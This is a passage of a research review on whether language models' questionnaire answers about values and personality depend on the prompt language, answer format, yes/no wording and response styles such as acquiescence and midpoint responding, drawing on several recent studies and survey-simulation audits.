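Some researchers doubt that a model's questionnaire answers reveal values in any language. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to ten models, most of them from 2023. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave models this test had instructed them to pick one of its four options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant gave an invalid one about a quarter of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. The researchers argue that if a model has to be forced to take a side, the side it takes is weak evidence of its values.

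Trivial changes in wording then altered the forced answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and a small model from the French company Mistral did so for 14. Each model's two furthest-apart results differed by more than the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The study did not vary the language, but a translator has to choose some equivalent of "view" or "thoughts", and that choice alone could change the answer.

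The researchers also had both models write a short text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in writing, and the Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement, though some of the changes should have gone that way if format effects were random. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged agreement, or the writing task may have encouraged disagreement.

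Evidence from more recent models also supports the format account. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) profiled eight open models in two ways. They first gave the models standard questionnaires on values and personality. They then took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies that human raters had linked to particular values and traits, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. A model that values kindness should assign higher probabilities to kind replies.

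For each model, the researchers then ranked the ten values by score. Rankings from a long and a short version of the same values questionnaire correlated at .74 on average, but rankings from the long version and from the reply probabilities correlated at only .31. For personality traits, the figures were .77 and .26. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they found closest to their own thinking, so the low agreement isn't simply because the two methods measure unrelated things.

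Song and colleagues think part of the reason is that models recognise what a questionnaire item is testing. A model can tell from the word "forgiving" that an item is about agreeableness and give the answer that its training favours. When asked which value or trait an item measured, models scored .69 to .83 out of 1 on questionnaire items, but .09 on the requests and replies. Rewriting the personality items to hide their purpose roughly halved the share of variation in answers that the trait explained, from .49 to .24. The effect on the values items was smaller and less certain (.53 to .43).

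This study did not vary the language either, but it varied the persona. Telling a model that it was elderly or right-wing, for instance, changed its questionnaire scores in much the same way as those groups differ among people, while the changes in reply probabilities did not match human differences. Changing the prompt language could likewise affect a model's questionnaire answers without affecting its ordinary replies, or affect the two differently. However, reply probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour, since a model may give a low probability to a particular phrasing of a view that it would express in other words.

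The answer format can reverse a comparison between countries. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models play respondents from 30 European countries, with every prompt in English. When the prompt gave only a numeric scale, such as 0 to 10, the models ranked the countries backwards on some items. Labeling the end points in words corrected the order. The models used the same associations with each country both times, but without the labels they apparently misread which end of the scale was high.

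Several other researchers are cautious for similar reasons. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that moral questionnaire profiles varied with the language but does not treat them as direct evidence of a model's moral orientation. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that a model's apparent match with human values depended on the prompt and on how the software picked each token. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims about what a model expresses in a specific setting and warn against "global" claims about the values it has. Answer format cannot fully explain the language differences, though, because Amayuelas and colleagues found them in free text, which had no answer scale.

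### Stable judgment

The remaining possible explanation is that a model reaches much the same judgment in every language and only the way it answers changes. It might choose "strongly agree" in one language and "agree" in another, or answer "yes" more often to one form of a question than to another.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) provides the older evidence for stability. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including translations and paraphrases, on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Most questions had two options, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. The researchers measured the average distance between the probabilities a model gave the options in each language and a central set of probabilities. The result is 0 if the probabilities are the same in every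 language and about .46 if the model switches completely from one option to the other.

Models with at least 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were relatively consistent across translations. The Llama model that agreed with a statement about work in five languages and disagreed in two has only 8 billion parameters, so its behaviour does not contradict this finding. In English, where the researchers also tested people, the large models were about as consistent as the people across paraphrases and related questions.

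Some features of the study favoured consistency. GPT-4 both wrote and translated the questions, and its translations may resemble one another more than a human translator's would. Some topics, such as Thanksgiving, were uncontroversial, and models were more consistent on those. The two-option format suits a test of stable judgment, because a model that agrees strongly in one language and mildly in another still chooses the same option. The study did not compare people's answers across languages, so it is unclear how consistent a bilingual person would have been.

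*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) supports the same view with 239 statements from websites that help voters choose a party. According to the summary in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the study found negligible overall differences between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Differences were significant on only a few issues, such as stronger support for environmental protection in three of the languages than in English. The researchers kept only the six of 15 models that passed their robustness tests, which probably also made consistency across languages more likely.

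The next experiment is more persuasive. When models were trained towards particular political views using only English text, their answers shifted almost equally in all five languages. We would expect this if a model draws on one set of judgments for every language, and it is hard to explain if each language has its own.

Some studies also find signs of a common profile beyond Western languages. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions in English and Chinese. Most comparisons showed no significant difference, though GPT and DeepSeek each differed on two dimensions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 models and found mostly secular answers that favoured self-expression in every language except Hindi, in which some models gave more traditional answers. A lack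 of significant differences does not prove that the judgments are the same, and the Hindi answers suggest that the common profile does not hold fully in every language.

None of these studies shows that the remaining differences are only in how models answer. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) examines that claim more directly, by varying the form of yes/no questions in six languages and interpreting each reply in two ways.

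### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when a researcher changes something other than the language. Meyer and colleagues' simple model of an answer helps to derive these predictions. It combines a trait, which moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions; a bias, which moves them in the same direction; and noise.

If community values are the cause, the trait changes with the language. If the model has inherited a response style, the trait stays the same, but the bias or the use of the scale changes to match the speakers' habits. If the model has a stable judgment, the trait also stays the same, but the response habits that change need not match anyone's. If the format determines the answer, there may be no trait to estimate, and the bias and the use of the scale depend on the details of the prompt.

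Suppose that a model's answers in English average 4.0 on forward-keyed items and 2.0 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.0 − 2.0)/2 = 4.0, and the bias is zero. In another language, the forward-keyed average is 4.5. If the reverse-keyed average falls to 1.5, the trait estimate rises to 4.5 and the bias stays at zero, as the community-values explanation predicts. If the reverse-keyed average rises to 2.5, the trait estimate stays at 4.0 and the bias rises to 0.5, so the model is only more inclined to agree. Without reverse-keyed items, a questionnaire would show the same half-point rise in both cases.

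| Test | Community values | Inherited style | Format | Stable judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-keyed items | Forward and reverse answers move in opposite directions | Both move in the same direction, as in speakers of the language | Changes depend on labels and wording | Trait estimate stays the same; bias may change |
| Ends and middle of the scale | Use changes only where opinions differ | Use matches that of speakers | Use changes with the number and labels of options | Use may change, without matching speakers |
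| Reversed option order | Language difference remains | Language difference remains | Difference shrinks or reverses | Trait estimate remains |
| Second translation | Difference remains | Difference remains | Difference changes or disappears | Side taken remains; strength may change |
| Second reading of the same reply | Both readings show the difference | Both readings show the difference | Chosen option and written reasons may conflict | Reading for meaning shows a smaller difference |

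To test whether a model uses the response scale differently in two languages, researchers need items on which its average opinion is the same in both, as in the second study by Hamamura and colleagues. Otherwise, more moderate opinions in Japanese would look like a tendency to choose the midpoint.

Reversing the option order checks whether apparent acquiescence is really a preference for a position. Suppose the options always run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and in one language the model favours the last option. It will agree more with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, just as it would if it were acquiescent. When the researcher reverses the order, the same preference will make it disagree more with both, whereas a model that tends to agree will still choose "agree" wherever it appears.

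A second translation mainly tests the format account, and *Language Non-Invariance* has tried one with five models. Using the official versions of the Political Compass, it found 13 differences between languages that did not depend on a few particular items. Twelve of them kept their direction and remained robust with independent machine translations of the English questionnaire into Spanish and French. This is evidence against the differences being accidents of one translation. It does not distinguish community values from an inherited style, because both would survive a new translation.

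Rewording all three versions, including the English one, changed the results more. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further to the economic right in Spanish than in English, but that difference disappeared. Four of the five models now scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English, compared with one before. This was partly because four models scored between 0.9 and 2.5 points further right on the reworded English statements. A difference between two languages can therefore depend on the wording of the original as much as on the translation. A different political test also showed differences between languages, but not always in the same models or directions.

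The second reading needs replies longer than a single letter. A reply might open with a polite "yes" and then reject the statement. A rule based only on the first word would count that reply as agreement, while a careful reader would count it as disagreement. If such openings are more common in one language, the rule will produce a language difference that the careful reader does not find, as stable judgment predicts. A difference that appears in both readings could come from values or from an inherited style.

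### Which explanations can be true together

A model could learn both community values and an inherited style from the same text, so these two explanations are easy to combine. An inherited style is also compatible with a stable judgment, since the model could make the same judgment in every language but express it as speakers of each language typically would.

The community-values and stable-judgment explanations contradict each other only when they are applied to the same model, topic and pair of languages. A model could give the same judgment in both languages on most topics and different judgments on a few. Amayuelas and colleagues found that language explained 11.4% of the variation in neutral passages about democracy but 2.8% for renewable energy, so a conclusion about one topic may not hold for another.

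The format account excludes the others only in its strongest form, in which no answer reflects a value. Röttger and colleagues do not claim this, since their models gave the same opinion on some statements however the researchers worded the prompt. In a weaker form, the format adds to any other effects. A one-point difference between Spanish and English could then consist of 0.5 points from opinion, 0.3 from acquiescence and 0.2 from wording, and evidence for one would not rule out the other two.

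## Whether models tend to agree, and whether that depends on the language

Acquiescence can explain a difference between a model's scores in two languages only if the model tends to agree in at least one of them. Most of the research uses yes/no questions in English, and the results are mixed.

### A first test with leading questions

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 176 two-option questions from a long-running American opinion survey and rewrote each one as a yes/no question that suggested the first option. One question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the pandemic. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". They sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. An acquiescent model should say "yes" to the new version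 more often than it chooses the first option in the original.

Six of the nine models moved towards agreement, by between 2 and 19 percentage points. One moved 12 points away from agreement, and two showed no significant change. The three Llama 2 models with 70 billion parameters responded most like people. They moved 7, 11 and 19 points towards agreement, and spelling errors, which hardly affect human answers, did not change their answers significantly. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved 5.5 points towards agreement, but scrambling the letters inside words moved its answers by 29 points, so the smaller shift is weak evidence of acquiescence.

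In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun objects to the wording "wouldn't you agree?" because it is not always clear whether "yes" to a negative question expresses agreement, and because negative wording is known to change people's answers. Speakers of different languages also answer negative questions differently, which the six-language study *Same Judgment, Different Yes* examines. The wording also hints at the expected answer, and a model that follows the hint may not agree unusually often when the question is neutral.

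### Five wordings in three languages

Braun therefore compared five wordings of the same questions. They came from nine tasks on legal documents, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid, whether evidence counts as hearsay or whether a sentence is a definition. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. Five models, released in 2024 or early 2025, answered 7,602 questions in every wording. A typical question looked like this:

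| Wording | Question | Answer that accepts the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"? | Valid |
| Yes/no | Is this clause valid? | Yes |
| Agree | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes |
| Negated | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Unclear |
| Disagree | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No |

In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when the question named it, the opposite of what a tendency to agree would produce. The plain yes/no wording increased the number of rejections by 31% to 203%, and "do you agree" increased it by 29% to 187%. "Don't you agree" had a smaller effect in the same direction.

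The "disagree" wording can show whether models prefer to reject a statement or prefer the word "no", because answering "no" to this wording means accepting the first option. Braun found that four of the five models gave more "no" answers to this wording than rejections to the neutral one. He concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The wording also affected answers in German and Polish, but he found no clear pattern across models.

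The evidence for a preference for the word itself is weaker than this suggests, because the comparison is between answers with opposite meanings. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question accepts the first option, so those answers should be compared with the neutral answers that also accept it. In all five models, "no" was less common than the neutral answers would predict. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accepted the first option in 86% of the neutral English questions, 67% of the "agree" questions and 41% of the "disagree" questions. Compared with its neutral answers, it rejected the first option more often under both wordings, by saying "no" to the "agree" question and "yes" to the "disagree" question.

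A cleaner test uses only the two opposite questions. A model that answers consistently says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so "yes" should make up 50% of its answers to the pair. Braun's counts give these shares:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
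| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

On this measure, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" in English, and all five did in Polish. This looks more like acquiescence than a preference for "no", but much of the lean comes from the "disagree" questions. In English, Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to 92% of the "disagree" questions but only 38% of the "agree" questions, perhaps because asking whether someone disagrees suggests that there is something to disagree with.

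These questions had correct answers, and some of the movement away from the first option was toward them. With the plain yes/no wording in English, Mistral's correct rejections rose by 181% and its mistaken ones by 49%. Gemma's correct rejections rose by 117% and its mistaken ones by 330%, though the mistaken ones started from a low level.

The same change in wording could also shift a model's answers in opposite directions in different languages. When the plain yes/no wording replaced the neutral one, Llama 3.1 8B accepted the first option 54 percentage points less often in German and 27 points less often in English, but 16 points more often in Polish. GPT-4o accepted it 20 points more often in German, but 26 points less often in English and 12 points less often in Polish.

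These differences cannot be attributed to language, because each language had its own tasks. The German questions were about void clauses in consumer contracts, the Polish ones were about abusive clauses, and the English ones mixed seven tasks. Braun also used only one prompt for each wording, so an oddity in a single German sentence could have affected all the German answers. He warns that results from legal texts may not carry over to other subjects, and a question with a correct answer is very different from a question about values. The yes/no prompts also always mentioned "yes" before "no", so a preference for the first answer in the prompt would look like a preference for "yes".

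### Splitting a yes/no tendency into its parts

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates four reasons why more recent models may say "yes". The answer may reflect the model's judgment, or a bias towards the word "yes", towards the answer printed first, or towards an affirmative answer in any form. Huang asked ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 20 moral dilemmas in English, in about 1.35 million requests. The amount of reasoning before answering varied, which gave 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In each dilemma, one course of action causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule.

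The method starts with a pair of opposite questions about the rule-breaking action: "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p+ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p− the probability that it endorses the action when "no" does. Then:

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

The first quantity, z, estimates the model's stance, and the second, b, estimates its preference for "yes". Both run from −1 to +1. A preference for "yes" raises p+ and lowers p−, so it tends to cancel out in the sum, while the stance moves both probabilities the same way and tends to cancel out in the difference. Comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items on a rating scale uses the same idea.

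Suppose a model says "yes" to the "approve" question 40% of the time and "yes" to the "oppose" question 30% of the time. It then says "no" to the "oppose" question 70% of the time, so p+ is 0.4 and p− is 0.7. The stance z is 0.1, slightly in favour of the action, and b is −0.3, a moderate pull towards "no". A model that always said "no" would have a z of 0 and a b of −1.

If the first prompt ended in "yes or no", the researcher also asks the questions with "no or yes". Suppose the model now says "yes" to the two questions 50% and 40% of the time. Then p+ is 0.5 and p− is 0.6, so the stance is still 0.1, but b is only −0.1. The average of the two values of b, −0.2, is the word effect, a pull towards "no" that remains when the order is balanced. Half the difference between them, (−0.3 − (−0.1))/2 = −0.1, is the position effect, and its negative sign means a pull towards the answer printed last.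 The two effects add up to the original −0.3.

The word effect still combines any preference for the word "yes" with any preference for affirmative answers. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters, telling the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Each question has eight versions, which combine two verbs, two meanings for the letters and two printed orders. Across the eight, each letter means "yes" equally often and comes first equally often, so preferences for a letter (the label effect) or a position cancel out. The stance also cancels out, because "yes" endorses the action in half the versions and rejects it in the other half. The remaining preference, verdict attachment, is the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones. If a model gave affirmative answers 60% of the time, its verdict attachment would be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

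### Two models with opposite problems

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the strongest overall pull (b = −0.91), saying "yes" to only about 5% of the questions, whether they asked about approving or opposing. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, while verdict attachment was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model therefore favored the word "no" and the answer printed last, but showed no sign of a general preference for negative verdicts. It would look strict in a survey that asked only whether it approved of various acts, and permissive in one that asked only whether it opposed them. The exact figures are uncertain because Huang could read only 81% of this model's replies in the main test as "yes" or "no".

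GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed nearly the reverse. Its b was −0.08, the sum of a word effect of −0.03 and a position effect of −0.05, so a test that only swapped "approve" and "oppose" would have shown almost no bias. Yet its verdict attachment was +0.42, the highest of all. When the answers were letters, it chose the letter that meant "yes" about 71% of the time.

The two results are hard to reconcile. A pull towards affirmative answers should also make a model say "yes" more often in an ordinary yes/no question. Either something must have offset the pull there, such as a bias against the word "yes", or the lettered format must have created it. Huang found attachment of +0.38 and +0.39 when the answers were numbers or plus and minus signs, so the attachment does not depend on the letters A and B.

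A model's measured tendency to agree depends on how the researcher forms the opposite question. In a further experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping the verb, asking once about one course of action and once about the alternative. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, and a word effect of −0.29 appeared. Sonnet 4.5 leaned even further towards "no", with b going from −0.91 to −0.96. Luna's apparent readiness to agree therefore depends at least as much on the pairing of "approve" and "oppose" as on the model.

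Of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the word effect clearly favoured "no" in 13 and "yes" in four, where "clearly" means that the 95% interval excluded zero. Verdict attachment with letters was clearly positive in nine and clearly negative in one. So current models more often favour the word "no", but those that favour a type of verdict usually favour the affirmative one. Huang cautions that favouring a word does not imply a tendency to agree with a statement's content. Verdict attachment is also different from flattering the user, since the user in these prompts never expressed an opinion.

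More reasoning usually weakened the strongest effects. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's b shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort, although its b hardly changed. A researcher who compares languages should therefore use the same reasoning setting for each, and check that the model reasons a similar amount in each, because Huang found that some models did no reasoning on most requests at the low setting.

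The questions were in English, but some versions used Chinese, French or German words as the answers. When the answers were the Chinese words for "yes" and "no", the pull towards "no" was 0.24 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.21 in GPT-5.5 and 0.28 in GPT-5.4 mini, all without reasoning. With the letters A and B, none of the three had a pull greater than 0.10 towards either letter. The preference for "no" is therefore not limited to the English word. This preference nearly disappeared when the same models reasoned more. These results do not show how the models would answer a question written in Chinese.

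### Undecided models lean more

Response bias had much less effect on dilemmas where a model had a firm view. Huang describes the pattern with a simple formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance, which Huang estimated separately from ratings of how acceptable each course of action was. m is the pull towards "yes", and s determines how gradually the answers change as the stance changes.

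The values m = −0.4 and s = 0.4 are close to those for the word effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. With these values, when the stance is exactly neutral (θ = 0), p+ is 0.27 and p− is 0.73, so b is −0.46. When the model strongly favours an action (θ = 0.8), p+ is 0.73 and p− is 0.95, so b is only −0.22. The underlying pull is the same in both cases, but it changes the answer less when the model's stance is strong.

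People with firm opinions are also less affected by changes in question wording. Tjuatja and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older models for acquiescence questions, where seven of the nine models changed their answers more on questions they had initially been less certain about. They did not find this pattern for most other types of question.

This complicates comparisons between languages. If a model is less decided in Swahili than in English, the same underlying pull m toward "no" will affect more of its Swahili answers, and a researcher would find a stronger tendency to say "no" in Swahili. A researcher could also miss a real bias, since a questionnaire full of uncontroversial statements can make a model look unbiased in every language.

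Despite the bias, the models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of replies when Huang let them state their decision in their own words. These decisions agreed well with the acceptability ratings (median correlation of .87 across dilemmas). This fits the stable-judgment explanation, at least within English.

### High and low leanings on rating scales

Most value questionnaires use rating scales, where a model can favour high or low numbers as well as a particular word. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality questionnaire of 300 statements and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each of five personality traits, between 40% and 60% of the statements were reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with them lowered the score for that trait.

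The researchers correlated respondents' average answers to the forward-keyed statements with their average answers to the reverse-keyed ones, before flipping any scores. A negative correlation means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in response bias. The correlations ran from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models.

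Under the researchers' simple model of an answer, response bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, where r is this correlation. For extraversion in models, that is (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 90%. Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. These percentages describe differences between respondents, so they do not mean that bias determined 90% of any one model's answers.

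The correlations stayed positive (+.55 to +.74) without the five models that gave the same number to every statement. Leaving out reverse-keyed statements that contained a negation hardly changed the result, so it is not explained by trouble with negation either, which the audit *Probable but Not Valid* raised as a possible problem in its synthetic respondents.

Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues argue that this does not look like acquiescence, which would push all models towards agreement. For the same reason, they doubt that training models to please users caused the bias. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire, so it was not random. The bias they measured is broader than acquiescence, because a model may give high numbers due to a tendency to agree or a tendency to choose the number 5 itself.

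Larger open models were not significantly less biased than smaller ones. Across the personality and risk questionnaires that had reverse-keyed items, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for ten commercial ones (including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4), and 0.09 for the average person. The study did not cover values or compare languages, and a bias that explains most differences between models need not explain the differences between one model's answers in two languages. But since models are biased in different directions, there is little reason to expect one correction for Japanese or Spanish to work for all of them.

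### Whether the frequency of "yes" explains a yes-bias

Psychologists usually explain people's tendency to say "yes" as a wish to please or to avoid confrontation. Another proposal is that people hear "yes" more often than "no", so children, and perhaps adults, learn it as a default answer. Researchers can test the second explanation with language models, because models learn from word patterns without the social pressures of a conversation. If frequency were enough to produce a yes-bias, models should have one too.

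Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. They used two sets of simple English questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. One set asked about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. The other gave a sentence of context, such as that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then asked whether Chao is helping Yan. They measured bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. A model that answered "yes" to 60 questions and "no" to 40 would score (60 − 40)/100 = +0.2.

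When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on the general knowledge set, and three of the four leaned towards "no" on the set with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed the lean of the MPT models on the first set and of the Falcon models on the second. A default answer learned from the frequency of "yes" should not have changed so easily.

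A second result is harder to explain with the frequency account. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred "yes" or "no" when given no question, and subtracted that preference from its answers. This should have removed the bias if a learned default caused it. When the prompt contained only the question, the subtraction instead reversed the average bias on both sets. On the general knowledge questions, an average bias of 0.20 towards "yes" would have become one of about 0.10 towards "no". When the prompt also contained examples, the subtraction removed 56% of the bias on one set and more than reversed it on the other. A correction estimated from other questions in the same set removed nearly all the bias in every case. The bias therefore seems to depend more on the questions than on a fixed preference for a word.

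Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that yes-bias in people is mainly social. Their results are evidence against the simplest form of the frequency account, but weaker evidence about people. Web text differs from the speech children hear, and a model's preference when it sees no question only roughly indicates how often each word occurred in its training. Children might also learn that "yes" is common in reply to particular kinds of question, which a single default preference would not capture. The models were fairly small by current standards, and further training had already changed some of them. Versions trained to follow instructions were less biased on average than the originals.

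If the frequency account is right, a model should lean furthest towards "yes" in the languages where "yes" is most common in the training text. Bhatt and Ivanova tested only English, so that prediction is still open. It would be harder to test in some languages, such as Irish, which has no general word for "yes" and whose speakers usually answer by repeating the verb.

### Whether this resembles human acquiescence

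Unlike human acquiescence, models' leanings have no consistent direction. There is therefore no good evidence that models generally tend to agree, although some seem to under certain wordings. The closest match to acquiescence is the verdict attachment that Huang found in some GPT models and in Claude Sonnet 5. These models answered affirmatively too often, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. But the attachment largely disappeared in Luna, the only model with strong attachment that Huang retested, when the opposite question took a different form. The word effect more often favoured "no", and models leaned in both directions on rating scales.

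There is much less evidence on national patterns, since only Braun's study, of these five, asked questions in more than one language. In Harzing's summary of human surveys, Polish respondents disagreed often. If models inherited that style, they would be expected to answer "yes" less often in Polish. Yet all five models answered "yes" to more than half of Braun's paired Polish questions. This is at most weak evidence against an inherited style, because the Polish questions came from a different task and we have no answers from Polish people to the same questions.

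A proper test would give a model the same pairs of opposite questions in several languages and in both printed orders, and would also give them to native speakers of each language. It would then check whether b is higher in languages whose speakers say "yes" to both questions more often.

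## Whether models use the ends and the middle of the scale as people do

If models inherit a response style from text, it is more likely to be extreme responding than acquiescence. Most evidence on how models use the ends and the middle of a scale comes from studies that use them in place of real respondents.

### Two audits with Lithuanian employees

*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) and its sequel, *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), compare models with the same 263 employees in Lithuania. In spring 2020, the employees filled in four online questionnaires about their work performance, attitudes to change at work, engagement with such change, and engagement with work in general. Of the 68 items, 51 had five answer options and 17 had seven. Thirteen items were reverse-keyed.

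For each of 100 of these employees, a model received a profile of eleven facts, such as age, education, position and how relevant recent changes at work had been to them. It then answered all 68 items as that person in a single Lithuanian reply. The prompt told models to use the full range of the scale and not to adjust answers to look good. The researchers included this instruction because several models had defaulted to the middle option in pilot runs.

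The August audit tested 37 models. The October audit kept 36 of them and added 11 newer ones. It also tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. For these, the researchers took the average of the options, weighted by probability, and rounded it to a single answer. The results in the October audit were:

| Respondents | End points | Midpoint | Shift towards agreement (in human standard deviations) |
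|---|---|---|---|
| 263 people | 27.0% | 21% | 0 |
| Median of 47 text-writing models | 3% | 38% | +0.21 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.4% | 33% | +0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | under 1% | 45% | +0.53 |
| 14 decision models | 0–20% | 22–43% | −0.27 to +3.54 |

In the August audit, all 37 models chose the end points less often than people did, by 12 to 27 percentage points, and the midpoint more often, by 5 to 29 points. Acquiescence varied in direction, with 29 models above the human average and eight below it, including all six Claude models. The models' average answer was 0.49 scale points lower than people's, so some of the extra midpoints could reflect less favourable answers rather than a preference for the middle.

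Newer models may use the ends of the scale even less than older ones. In the October audit, the median share of answers at the ends was 2% for the 11 newer models and 4% for the older ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of answers to each item also fell, from 0.56 of the human spread in older models to 0.46 in newer ones, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers suggest that companies may be training models to give moderate answers, but they did not test this explanation.

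Asking models for more variety helped a little. The August audit tested six models with an instruction to use the whole scale, including the extremes, and to vary their answers as a real person would. End points rose from 4% to 10% of their answers, and midpoints fell from 37% to 32%. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees had almost no effect.

### A careful guess also avoids the ends

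These results look like midpoint responding, but a model could produce many of them without any response style. When a model plays a particular employee, it is partly predicting that person's answers, and the safest prediction about a stranger is usually moderate.

For example, on one item in the August audit, 30 people rated the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5. Eight chose 1, 13 chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4. Someone who knew these totals but nothing about the individuals would do best to guess 2 every time, and so would never choose an end point, although 27% of the people did. gpt-5.4-mini did almost exactly this, answering 2 in 552 of 560 attempts. Its average of 1.99 was close to the human average of 2.07, but its answers showed almost none of the variation between people.

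A statistical model in the October audit supports this explanation. The researchers fitted a regression to the answers of the other 163 employees to predict the probability of each answer from a person's profile. They scored how closely the resulting distribution of answers matched the human one, where 1 means identical. When they rounded each prediction to a single answer, the score was 0.64, below the median of 0.75 for text-writing models. The score rose to 0.99 when they drew answers at random from the predicted probabilities. The regression had no tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, so the rounding must have caused the mismatch.

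The decision models' probabilities, averaged over respondents, were likewise much closer to the human distribution than their rounded answers were. For one item, the decision model Jev 1.13 gave the five options probabilities of 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01. The rounded answer is 3, the midpoint, which hides the slight lean towards 4.

Text-writing models don't round this way, but they tend to repeat one answer. When the August audit asked 31 models to play the same person 20 times, their answers to "I don't like changes" had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points. A model that repeats its best guess about each person will use the ends of the scale less than a group of people does.

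This explanation accounts for the missing end points better than for the extra midpoints. If most people answer 4 on an item, the best guess is 4, so something else must explain why a model answers 3. Still, a low share of end points in a study with personas is weak evidence of how the model would answer a value survey without one.

The profile also affects when a model uses the ends of the scale. Gemini 3 Flash used all five options for "I don't like changes", but its answers mainly followed how relevant the person had said recent changes were to them (a correlation of −.94, against −.14 among people). One woman who had reported low relevance chose 3, but the model, playing her, answered 5 in 12 of 20 attempts and 4 in the other eight. Profiles with more suggestive details could therefore lead the same model to choose the end points more often.

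### More extreme averages from less varied answers

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, seem to have found the opposite of what the two audits found. They studied 19 staff at after-school programmes in the south-eastern United States. Each had given an interview of about 15 to 25 minutes and answered 15 items on their reasons for exercising. The scale had six options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no midpoint.

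GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered the items in the role of each person. All four versions of the prompt gave background on the research, and three of them added the interview, demographic facts, or both. The researchers ran each version at two temperatures.

People's average answers were fairly low on the first seven items, such as "I exercise because other people say I should", and higher on the other eight, such as "I value the benefits of exercise". The models' averages were even lower on the first seven and even higher on the other eight, but their answers to each item varied much less from person to person than the real answers did.

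A model's average answer can be more extreme than people's even if the model chooses the end points less often. Suppose ten people answer an item on the six-point scale with 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6. Their average is 4.6, and 30% of their answers are end points. A model that answers 5 all ten times has an average of 5.0, which is further from the centre of the scale (3.5), but it never uses an end point. Zhang and colleagues compared averages and variances, not how often each group chose the end points, so their models may have chosen them more or less often than the people did.

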